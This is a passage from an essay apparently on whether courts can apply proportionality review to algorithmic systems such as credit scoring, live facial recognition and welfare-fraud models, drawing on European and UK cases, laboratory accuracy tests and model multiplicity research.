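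Hubrig welcomes the presumption but calls the other half of the ruling a fatal change of course, because people can look inside the system only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of it. In Hubrig's view, the right of access then only limits damage and no longer lets people control their own data. The objection is strong as policy, because somebody who plans to apply for a mortgage next year would gain most from an explanation now. It is weaker as a reading of the GDPR, where the right applies to automated decisions with significant effects, although the words "at least in those cases" leave some room for a broader right.

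Austria's highest administrative court ruled similarly in June 2026 (reproduced by gesetzefinden.at, 2026). It held that the right to an explanation applies only if there is an automated decision under Article 22, and that a credit report counts as such a decision if it plays a decisive role in what a third party decides. Other Austrian bodies have been tougher on credit bureaus. PPC Land reports that the Federal Administrative Court ordered the bureau KSV1870 to explain its scoring in August 2025, and that an Austrian authority found automated credit scoring unlawful a month later.

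These courts tie the right to an explanation to Article 22, so narrowing Article 22 would also narrow the right. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would fundamentally change its rules on automated decisions, according to PPC Land. The changes needed legislative approval, which PPC Land expected to take years.

### A clear explanation of a bad score

The Dresden court had also ordered Schufa to explain how meaningful the man's score was. The Federal Court of Justice found that wording too vague and added that the GDPR gives him no right to such an explanation. A refused customer may learn how Schufa calculated her score, but the court reasoned, according to Pfitzer, that the right of access does not extend to information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound.

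A lender that scored people by the first letter of their surname could explain every refusal: "You were refused because your name begins with M. With an A, you would have got the loan." The explanation would be short, clear and true, and would include a counterfactual, but the score would still be worthless. Conversely, a model might predict defaults very well while its owner struggles to explain any of its results.

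The explanation Anna received therefore leaves most of the proportionality test's questions unanswered. It doesn't show whether the scores predicted who would pay, whether the bureau could have managed with less data, or how many reliable borrowers besides Anna the system rejects.

Defenders of the fourth view can reply that individual explanations can reveal patterns when they are collected. If a consumer group gathered a thousand of them and found that most listed moving house near the top, it would have good reason to investigate. Mistakes in the data would also come to light, because the people they harm have the strongest motive to find them. This is a sound argument for explanations, but the sample would be badly skewed because it would contain only people who were turned down and then asked why. It could not show how the same factor affected people who were accepted.

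Closed inspection could fill some of this gap if judges used it more ambitiously. The Vienna expert wanted a year's worth of other people's scores only to check whether the company had described its rule truthfully. Those scores would also provide some initial evidence about the whole system, and with repayment records added, a court-appointed expert could test whether they predicted repayment. But neither the CJEU nor the Wiesbaden court required this test, and a claimant who asks only for an explanation gives a court little reason to order it.

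Regulators are better placed to check whether a score works. The German statute at issue in OQ's case allowed businesses to use a score only if the data behind it were demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. Hesse's commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020 on the ground that nobody had established a breach of that statute. The uncertainty therefore counted against OQ, who knew least about the model.

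Germany has had a new provision on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, since 20 November 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), describes it as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring in Germany. A draft banned the use of address data without exceptions, and the industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to the ban. Such a ban protects people in poor neighbourhoods even if none of them asks for an explanation, but the legislature must first decide that it is worth the lost accuracy.

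## View five: proportionality review is the wrong tool

A legislature can ban the use of address data without waiting for anyone to sue. Some critics think most protection against scoring and matching systems should come from such rules, because governments pass the proportionality test too easily. Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that lawyers exaggerate the problem of opacity and that a court could check a model more thoroughly than it has ever been able to check an official.

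### A test that governments pass too easily

Belgium's number-plate cameras show how little the requirement of a legitimate aim restrains a government. As Smuha (2024) recounts in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, the state installed them after the terrorist attacks of 2016 to catch terrorists and other criminals. It later used them to find stolen cars and drivers with unpaid fines, and most recently people who owe tax or alimony. Each of these aims is legitimate, and a court considering each extension separately would probably approve them all. Yet in some cases up to 80 percent of the alerts were false, and the authorities lacked the staff to go after the cars.

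Judges could stop a system like this at the suitability stage, but they often ask for very little there. The court in The Hague did not require the Dutch state to show that SyRI had achieved anything, and in *Shvidler* a "plausible contribution" was enough. If judges defer to an authority that has no figures, the missing evidence does not count against it.

Small harms to many people are also hard to bring before a court. The Court of Appeal weighed the benefits of the Cardiff cameras against their effect on Edward Bridges alone. Smuha adds that a judgment normally covers only the claimant's own case and leaves the same faulty system's other decisions in place. The judgment may also come too late. In Britain's Post Office scandal, people whom a flawed computer system had wrongly implicated in theft spent years in prison, and some died before a court cleared them.

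English procedure leads judges to rely on documents. In judicial review, the usual way to challenge a public authority, the court ordinarily hears no witnesses and orders no disclosure, and the claimant has at most three months to start unless the court extends the time. Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, that some of these rules could put "near-insuperable impediments" in the way of people challenging automated decisions unless courts apply them flexibly.

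The lecture also cited a 2021 case, *A*, in which the Supreme Court cautioned against asking judges to work out statistically whether a government policy carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness. Sales thinks judges are not well equipped to do this. Yet the rate of false alerts and the difference in that rate between Black and white passers-by are both statistics. Judges who avoid statistical questions can still learn what the police intended from a policy and an impact assessment, but they will not learn from these documents what happened on the street.

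Even a claimant who wins may not stop the system. Sales found it hard to identify any case where a court had granted a remedy that it expected to cause chaos. He suggested that judges may have to word their orders to give an authority time to repair an expensive system that generally works.

### Weighing without a scale

Some critics would reject the proportionality test even if judges applied it strictly. Tsakyrakis (2009), in *Proportionality*, called it "a misguided quest for precision and objectivity" and wanted courts to address the moral issues directly. Tsakyrakis's later *Total Freedom* suggests that judges like the test because it eases their anxieties about their legitimacy.

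Software may make this temptation stronger, because a learned system produces so many numbers. In the invented benefits agency, the score caught 1,000 cheats and produced 4,000 false alerts. A judge could quote both figures and appear to have weighed something, but no calculation from them can determine how many families it is acceptable to deprive of rent money to catch one more cheat.

The legal scholar Francisco Urbina presents this objection as a dilemma, which Stacey describes in *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, a review of Urbina's book. If judges try to add up gains and losses, they compare things that have no common measure and overlook why rights deserve special protection. If they instead reason freely about what is morally justified, they avoid both problems, but nobody can predict the result. Urbina (2014) argued in *Is it Really That Easy?* that this second approach gives judges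 no guidance at all. He proposes defining rights narrowly and never allowing a government to limit them. For a fraud score, one such right might be the right not to be investigated because of one's ethnic origin, however much accuracy the agency would gain by using it.

In *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, Möller replies that balancing need not involve measuring. When people say that privacy and security need balancing, they mean that the two conflict and that somebody must make a moral argument about how much of each to protect. Stacey thinks that judges who reason from a constitution's principles are about as predictable as judges who interpret any other law, and suspects that Urbina's absolute rights rely on balancing too. The German ruling on police data analysis fits that suspicion. The judges weighed how intrusive the analysis was against what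 the police stood to gain, and the result looks like an absolute rule against using self-learning systems before there is an identifiable danger.

So this criticism counts against judges who present a ratio as if it were a reason. It is weaker against the test as a whole, because an authority must at least produce facts to answer the questions about suitability and necessity, and a judge who went straight to the moral issue would still need those facts.

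### Bans, licences and an algorithm commission

Critics who find the test too weak can turn to legislation. A legislature could ban some uses outright. It could also require licences, so that an agency could not use a model until a regulator had tested it. The regulator, rather than the first people the model scored, would then find the faults.

*Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Sales, 2019) proposes an expert "algorithm commission" of programmers, helped by lawyers and ethicists. The commission would examine important systems before public bodies adopted them, and check the results again after a set time. Companies would have to trust it with secret code, which it would keep confidential, but it would hear from outside groups and publish as much of its findings as it could. A court with a technical question could refer the code to the commission, which could ask the court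 for guidance on human rights. Referral would spare the parties a long contest between rival experts.

Sales admitted that the proposed commission would not be cheap and would have difficulty finding all the important private systems. The public sector alone would keep it busy. In a 2024 National Audit Office survey, which Sales cites in his later lecture, 70 percent of government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI.

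Britain has moved slowly towards anything of this kind. Lord Clement-Jones introduced a bill to require impact assessments and transparency standards for public-sector algorithms (Parallel Parliament, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, 2024). In December 2025, the law firm HSF Kramer wrote that there was still no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans a review and calls the creation of such a framework "the most significant current challenge in public law" (Local Government Lawyer, *Law Commission to review public sector use of AI in automated decisions*).

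Defenders of the courts can point out that legislatures and regulators fail as well. The Dutch parliament passed the SyRI law without a debate, and a court had to order Hesse's data protection commissioner to act against Schufa. Official warnings may achieve little without enforcement. Smuha describes a spreadsheet that about 158 Dutch municipalities used to profile people for welfare fraud. It treated being a taxi driver or hairdresser as a warning sign. In 2020 the ministry of social affairs urged the municipalities to stop using it because it breached the GDPR, but some were still using it in 2022.

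Judges sometimes open systems that officials want to keep closed. The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, which automated decisions on social assistance, refused to give a journalist the source code, calling it a trade secret. A court ruled that the code was a public document. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes this dispute and argues from Dutch, Italian and German cases that judges play a pivotal role in making sense of automated decisions.

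An expert commission could therefore find out how a system behaves, and a court could decide whether that behaviour is justified. That would largely answer the complaint that judges lack expertise. It would do less to reduce deference, because judges might trust the commission's conclusions as readily as they now trust a minister's. Sales saw a version of this danger in "an expert elite monitoring an expert elite", and hoped that open procedures would reduce it.

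### An official cannot be rerun

The opposite criticism starts with what courts know about the people whom software replaces. Suppose a claimant suspects that her caseworker is more likely to investigate people born abroad. The caseworker has decided 400 cases, and she investigated 12 of the 60 foreign-born claimants (20 percent) and 51 of the other 340 (15 percent). Chance could easily produce that gap, and the files may have differed in other ways. A lawyer can ask the caseworker for her reasons, but the caseworker may not know them all. Nobody can test her by giving her the same files again with the countries of birth switched, because she would remember them or guess the purpose.

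To test whether a frozen fraud model uses country of birth, the agency can copy its 100,000 files, mark every claimant as foreign-born, change nothing else and run the model again. If another 700 people now score above the threshold, the change in birthplace is the cause. This works equally well on a neural network that nobody can read, and no court has ever had evidence of this quality about a caseworker. Passing this test would not clear the model completely, since a model that ignored birthplace could still penalise a postcode where many immigrants live.

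English judges already tend to resist new reasons that an official offers after someone has challenged a decision, Sales explains, because even an honest person may rationalise. Automated systems can keep a good record of how they reached each result. They can also apply a rule consistently and without personal whim across far more cases than an official could compare, provided they have not picked up biases from their programming or data. Sales expects judges to face many of the same difficulties with machine learning as with other statistical and technical evidence.

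A class action in Idaho supports this more optimistic view, although Smuha presents it as a warning. The state used a formula to set benefit budgets for disabled adults, and people whose budgets had suddenly shrunk sued. The litigation exposed weights that cut budgets for needs that should have raised them. An entry for "other neurological impairment(s)" cut a person's budget by 8,095 dollars, and a high need for help with feeding cut it by 5,715. Smuha is right that a human assessor would hardly have made this mistake, but an assessor who was unfair in a subtler way would have left no such figures to examine. The formula was a regression, whose weights an expert can read. With a neural network, the experts would have had to add an impairment to people's files and see whether their budgets fell.

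Such tests help only those who can run them, and a model that is testable in principle may be closed to everyone with a reason to test it. Poland's tax administration uses a system called STIR to flag suspicious bank transactions, and can freeze a company's accounts as a result. According to Smuha, several companies went to court but could not contest the system's findings because they knew too little about how it worked. Under the statute behind STIR, disclosing the algorithm or its risk indicators without authority is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

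As a partial answer, Sales suggests that courts might shift the burden to the authority where there are signs that a whole system is at fault. The authority would have to explain the system's operation and results beyond the claimant's own case. It could then either run the tests itself or lose the case. But the claimant would still need some initial sign of a fault, which is hard to find from outside.

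A model's mistakes also spread further than an official's, because a prejudiced caseworker affects only her own caseload, while one edit to a program affects everyone's. After President Trump ordered the detention of more immigrants in his first term, the US immigration authorities removed "release" from the recommendations their risk assessment tool could give any official. A test would easily detect the edit, but by then it might have affected thousands of people.

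A model that is easier to test than the people it replaces is not necessarily better than they are. When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to correct teachers' predictions and lowered almost 40 percent of A-level grades. The government abandoned the model after a public outcry and used the teachers' predictions. Teachers have biases too, but the regulator had noted that studies tended to find them small and inconsistent. A court comparing a model with human judgement would need error rates for both, and agencies may never have measured their staff's error rates.

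Rerunning the model also cannot replace hearing from the person affected. Sales points out that a person may have relevant circumstances that the system was not trained to handle, and that people value being heard by another human being. And where an official acts on a score, testing the model can establish who gets a high score, but not whether the official ever disagrees with it.

### Where the views disagree about facts

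Much of the argument about legal method depends on whether a court can know that a system works. Supporters of the SyRI ruling don't need an answer, because they make the state bear the risk that the court doesn't know. The English approach largely leaves the answer to police forces and their laboratories. Those who would ban unreadable models think that good average results don't help a passenger who can't contest her own result. Critics who find the test too weak doubt that judges can handle the figures. Those who think lawyers exaggerate opacity expect courts to get better figures on these systems than they have ever had on human officials.

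Whether a court can know of a milder alternative is just as disputed. The SyRI claimants could not prove that the alternative they proposed would be enough. A court that expects claimants to build and test a rival system will almost never find a milder alternative. If it expects the authority to have tried simpler options first, it may find that nobody kept the results.

People on all sides also disagree about how much access these answers require. If testers only need to submit altered files and see the scores, a company can keep its formula secret and still face a serious test. If they also need the weights and training data, courts will have to order the kind of disclosure that nobody ordered in the Cardiff case.

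## Can a court tell whether the system works?

To prove that live facial recognition is suitable, a police force would have to show how many wanted people the system detects and how many other people it flags. The court could conclude little from these figures unless it also knew how many wanted people passed the cameras and what the officers would have achieved without the system.

### The same cameras on two streets

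Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90 percent of the people on the list and wrongly flags one in 6,000 of the others, rates close to those found in British laboratory tests. It raises 18 correct alerts and about 17 false ones (99,980 divided by 6,000). If officers stop everyone it flags, about 48 percent of the people they stop will not be on the watchlist.

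The police then move the cameras to a street where 200 of the 100,000 passers-by are on the list. The system now raises 180 correct alerts and still about 17 false ones, so about 92 percent are right. The model and its threshold are the same as before. In general,

share of alerts that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, d the share of watchlisted people the system detects, and f the share of other people it wrongly flags. A manufacturer can supply estimates of d and f, but b depends on where the police put the cameras and whom they are looking for.

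Accuracy therefore depends on the deployment as well as the model. A police force that has shown that most of its alerts are correct outside one station has not shown this for the next station. In the South Wales case, it was a question of legality whether officers had grounds to expect watchlisted people at the location. The answer also largely determines whether an alert is worth acting on.

In 2026 the British Transport Police tried out facial recognition cameras at busy London stations. By late June they had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Carter (2026) reports in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that the trial ended with more than half a million faces scanned, one false alert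 and no arrests. That is a very low rate of false alerts, but the trial produced no arrests to weigh against the scanning. A court can't tell from these totals whether wanted people stayed away or the cameras missed them.

### What the threshold does

The best measurements of detection come from staged tests. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used video of 401 people, mostly actors and some police cadets. They walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each during real deployments in the summer of 2022. The laboratory ran the video through the software, which compared the faces with about 180,000 custody photographs. The laboratory added the participants' own photographs to measure detection and left them out to measure false alerts.

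| Threshold | Watchlisted people detected | False alerts, all participants | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, white participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 87% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 finds a few more wanted people but produces 24 times as many false alerts. The measured false-alert rates are much higher than a police force should expect, because the laboratory used a huge watchlist to produce enough mistakes to count. For a list of 18,000, it divides the rates by ten, which gives one false alert in about 5,700 passes at threshold 55. At threshold 50, the rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, although national police guidance suggests staying below 1 in 1,000. The laboratory therefore considered the software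 inequitable at threshold 50 with a list of 18,000, but equitable with a list of 1,800.

The software used in London and South Wales comes from another company, NEC. Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) found a similar pattern in an earlier version of the same test. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people who set off false alerts were Black, although Black participants made 29 percent of the passes. Raising the threshold to 0.64 eliminated the false alerts but reduced the share of people on the list whom the software detected from 94 percent to 79 percent.

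Police forces can search 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from, say, a security camera. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test of this search reports that the software returned a match more than 99 percent of the time if the right person was in the database. At a lower setting, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 9.9 percent for Black women. Forces sometimes prefer the lower setting. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces successfully lobbied to use a version known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects.

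A trained officer checks the results of such a search before anyone acts on them, so these rates do not measure wrongful arrests. But they show why a judge who is told that a product is accurate should ask at which setting, and whether the police use that setting. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known to ask about this. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

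### Eighteen thousand scans without a mistake

Suppose a police force tells a court that its system's false-alert rate for Black women is below 1 in 6,000, and its tests on Black women have produced no false alerts. How many scans of Black women must those tests include before the court should believe the claim?

To support its claim at 95 percent confidence, the force needs about 18,000 scans of Black women without a false alert, and more if one occurs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 6,000, the chance of n scans in a row without a false alert would be (1 − 1/6,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 18,000. With fewer scans, a system with that rate would have more than a 5 percent chance of producing no false alerts by luck.

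The 2026 test included 60 Black women, who made about 600 passes. One pass against the test's watchlist of 180,000 photographs offers about as many chances of a mistake as ten passes against 18,000, so these 600 passes are equivalent to about 6,000 against the smaller list. That is a third of the number needed to support the claim.

Even this figure overstates what the test can show. Some faces are more prone to false matches than others, so ten walks by one woman are not ten independent trials. At threshold 55 the laboratory counted seven false alerts from three people, and its averages for each group imply that one Black woman caused five of them. With one such woman among the 60, nobody can tell from the test whether the software is more prone to false matches for Black women in general or only for her.

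The laboratory still classed the software as equitable at threshold 55, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. It also said that there were too few false alerts to reveal such differences. A lawyer could easily quote the first finding without the second, but a result that is not significant can mean either that the groups fare alike or that the test was too small to show that they don't.

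This matters for the London case, where a witness called the laboratory's earlier results reassuring and nobody went through the text with the judges. Mansfield's estimate of one false alert in 6,000 passes rests on twelve false alerts. Seven people set them off, four of them Asian, three Black and none white. The difference between ethnic groups was not statistically significant, and Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above partly to keep such differences small. The results may well justify some reassurance, but a judge who had seen those numbers would have known how little data supported it.

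The selection of participants also limits what the tests can show. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* objects that young people are poorly represented in the test data, even though the police use the cameras around schoolchildren. In the 2023 test, all the participants under 18 attended on the busiest day, when taller people often hid shorter ones from the camera, so Mansfield could not fully separate the effect of age from that of the crowd.

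### From the test to the street

Essex Police provide the clearest example of a test result that did not hold in use. Their software comes from Corsight, the company whose product the laboratory tested in 2026. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the force had said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally, but that figure came from the test of NEC's software. University of Cambridge researchers then sent paid actors past the force's own cameras. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist, compared with 89 percent in the laboratory's test at the same threshold.

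The cameras and streets differed, and the software versions may have too, so a court judging Essex has reason to prefer the Cambridge figure. The researchers also found that the system was more likely to recognise Black participants than others. One of them, the criminologist Matt Bland, told Liberty Investigates that a Black offender passing the cameras therefore had a greater chance of being identified (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). A count of false alerts would not show this disparity, because the people identified really were on the list.

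Essex paused its deployments in August 2025 and resumed them in April 2026. According to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the cameras had since scanned 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests with no false matches.

London's figures are larger and also favourable. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year. That is about 1 in 250,000, far lower than the laboratory's estimate for NEC's software. The higher thresholds the force adopted in 2024 probably explain part of the difference. In the year to September 2025, the force made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. If every arrest followed a correct alert, at least about 99 percent of the alerts were right. On this evidence, the force's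 deployments look more like the second street in the invented example than the first.

The race figures are harder to interpret. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people, and BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force as saying that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the force is right depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned. If half were Black, and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about 5 percent of the time. If 30 percent were Black, the figure would be less than 0.2 percent. A court in London would need to ask who had walked past the cameras, which the police in Cardiff could not say about theirs.

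A court would need both street data and staged tests because they have opposite weaknesses. Street data include millions of scans but no record of the wanted people the cameras missed, and usually no breakdown of the crowd. In a staged test, the researchers know who everybody is but can include only a few hundred participants.

### Arrests and recovered money

The police usually defend facial recognition by citing the arrests it leads to. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the 962 arrests involved people suspected of violence against women and girls. The academic Gikay (2026) cites the same year's arrests when arguing against proposals for a ban.

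These arrests have value, but the total does not show how many happened because of the cameras. The officers beside a van could have spent the day visiting the last known addresses of the same wanted people, and police would have caught some of those people the following week anyway. A force could measure the cameras' effect by randomly assigning days to camera deployments or ordinary searches, with the same number of officers, and comparing how many wanted people each method found.

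The right comparison also depends on the authority's stated aim. Arrests are the right thing to count if the aim is to find wanted people, but if it is to make London safer, the court needs crime figures from similar places with and without cameras. The Cambridge researchers looked at crime in Essex and, according to Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, found no noticeable effect during or after deployments. A van that parks in a town for a few hours might also have effects too small to measure. Still, a force that claimed to reduce crime would need this kind of study.

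Recovered money is even weaker evidence. The invented benefits agency would catch some cheats and recover money from them even if it chose its 5,000 cases by lottery. The sum is evidence for the score only when the agency compares it with what 5,000 random checks would recover.

### Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and France

Rotterdam made roughly this comparison. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked its 30,000 or so welfare recipients with a model that used 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model and internal documents for *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. According to those documents, the city found the model only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks caught ten cheats in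 every 100 investigations, such a model would catch 15, and the other 85 people investigated would have done nothing wrong.

The journalists could show who received high scores, but Rotterdam, citing privacy, withheld the data on whether those people had committed fraud. Without it, the journalists could not test whether the model was less accurate for women than for men. The city's code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

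Amsterdam tried much harder with Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which new welfare applications need investigating. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, none of them gender, age or nationality, and its design was fairly easy for people to understand. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on older applications and had experts check the people it flagged.

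In that trial, people without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much this finding depends on the choice of measure.

| For the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
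| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of innocent applicants wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. No adjustment can equalise all these measures at once when the true share of faulty applications differs between groups. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

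The city then weighted past cases in the training data differently depending on the person's nationality. On the older applications, the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, and the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model could judge which applications deserved investigation better than staff could.

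These results did not hold for new applicants. In a 2023 pilot, the model assessed nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and was no better at picking the right ones. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. The city stopped the pilot in November, after spending about 500,000 euros.

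One reason may be that more than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. This mismatch probably left the threshold too low. It doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports offers no firm answer.

Sources also disagree about what the pilot compared. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with their earlier record. If Lighthouse Reports is right, a change in the applicants could account for some of the difference. The caseworkers too had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the city went back to relying on them.

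The main lesson for a court is that a test on old files was wrong about both accuracy and bias, even though the developers were careful and open. An agency that offers only such a test has not yet shown how its system treats current applicants.

Much less is known about the French system. The national family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners are suing over the model, alleging that it discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities. The court may have to order the first audit itself or decide without one.

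### If a possible contribution is enough

Defenders of these systems can reply that suitability was meant to require only a possible contribution to the aim, not such proof. The courts that reviewed SyRI and passenger screening were both lenient on this point, with good reason. A new system has no record, so a court that demanded one before the first deployment would forbid the trial that could provide it. Gikay similarly argues that earlier bans would have prevented the police from gaining experience and commissioning independent tests.

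Nearly every system described here meets that standard. Rotterdam's model did better than chance, Smart Check found some faulty applications, and even the station cameras could have caught someone if a person being sought had walked by. The test therefore rules out only systems that are useless by design, such as a credit score based on surnames.

If courts keep the low standard, they need to ask about effectiveness later, when they assess fair balance. A judge cannot answer the fourth *Bank Mellat* question without some idea of how far the measure advances its aim. In the Croydon pilot, the cameras scanned about 2,700 people for every arrest. Whether that is proportionate depends on how many of those arrests the police would not have made without the cameras. A judge who accepts at the suitability stage that a measure might help, and then treats that benefit as proven when striking the balance,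 has not assessed how effective the measure is.

This leniency should also be temporary. In a system's first months, an authority can fairly say that it has no results yet, and a court could uphold the system on condition that the authority measures them. Amsterdam needed only a short pilot to find that its model was no improvement. The Metropolitan Police have used live facial recognition since 2016. If an authority has had years to run a comparison and has not done so, a court should not give it the benefit of the doubt about the result.

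## Can a court tell whether a less intrusive system would do?

A system can work well and still be unnecessary, because something less intrusive might work about as well. Necessity is the hardest part of the proportionality test to apply to software, because the court has to compare the system with an alternative that usually nobody has built. The defendant is best placed to build one, because it has the old case files and the engineers, but it would be working against its own case. The SyRI claimants had neither, and they lost on this point.

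### What could the authority do instead?

An authority could let its staff choose whom to check instead of using a model. To compare the two, the court would need the staff's results, measured in the same way as the model's. Amsterdam could tell that Smart Check was no improvement because it had an earlier record of its caseworkers' choices.

The authority could also keep the system but give it less data or use it in fewer places. The effect is often easy to test. Engineers can delete the health records from the training data, refit the model and count how many known frauds it now misses. A police force can rerun old test footage to see how many correct matches it would lose by raising the matching threshold.

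The authority could also switch to a model that people can read or that treats a particular group less harshly. A defendant will usually answer that any other model would catch fewer cheats or approve more bad loans. Much of the research on alternatives is about whether that is true.

### Many models are about equally good

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a prediction task almost never has a single best solution, which is what someone assumes when they claim that only one model will do. They treat two models as equivalent if their accuracy on the same test data differs by less than a small amount that depends on the context. Many models are usually equivalent in this sense, because they can make the same number of mistakes about different people. For example, a model that is right about eight people out of ten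 could be wrong about any of 45 different pairs.

Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. It can arise when engineers train the same kind of model twice and change only the random numbers used in training. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model picked at random from the good models may be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory of them.

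Black and colleagues write about American disparate impact law, under which a claimant first shows that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. If the business then shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same need. Black and colleagues conclude that it "makes little sense" to call a model necessary if reasonable effort would turn up an equally accurate one with less discriminatory effect.

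European judges could use this reasoning, but it only partly answers their question. Multiplicity makes it very likely that equally accurate models exist, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them uses less data or is easier to read. American researchers also tend to look for models that reduce one measurable thing, the gap between the shares of each group that a model selects. Intrusiveness has no such measure. A model that drops health records but relies more on people's addresses is less intrusive in one way and perhaps more so in another. A judge has to decide which kind of intrusion matters more before anyone can search for a less intrusive model.

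### Three rules against 130 factors

The best-known argument for readable models is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again, with three rules that a program derived from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, so if staff enter 1 percent of them wrongly, more than half of all assessments will contain an error.

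The comparison shows that secrecy and complexity did not visibly improve accuracy in one county. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Rudin also claims more broadly that simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age, income or past offences. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Benefit and credit records are structured data, but photographs are not, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. A court reviewing facial recognition therefore has to consider mainly whether the system could be used more narrowly or not at all.

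A readable model can also be objectionable. The first of the three rules treats young men as likely offenders because of their age and sex. A judge might well refuse to accept that rule, but would at least see it straight away.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an unreadable model when a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This may be nearly as useful to a court, since it would supply the missing comparison. The comparison is also becoming easier to make. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds almost all the near-optimal small decision trees for a dataset, using orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods. A small decision tree is a short series of questions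 that a claimant could work through on paper.

### Six extra frauds

Suppose an agency can inspect 500 of its 10,000 claimants each year. It tries three ways of choosing them.

| Method | Frauds found | Innocent people inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 100 | 400 |
| Published score with twelve rules | 94 | 406 |
| Random choice | 20 | 480 |

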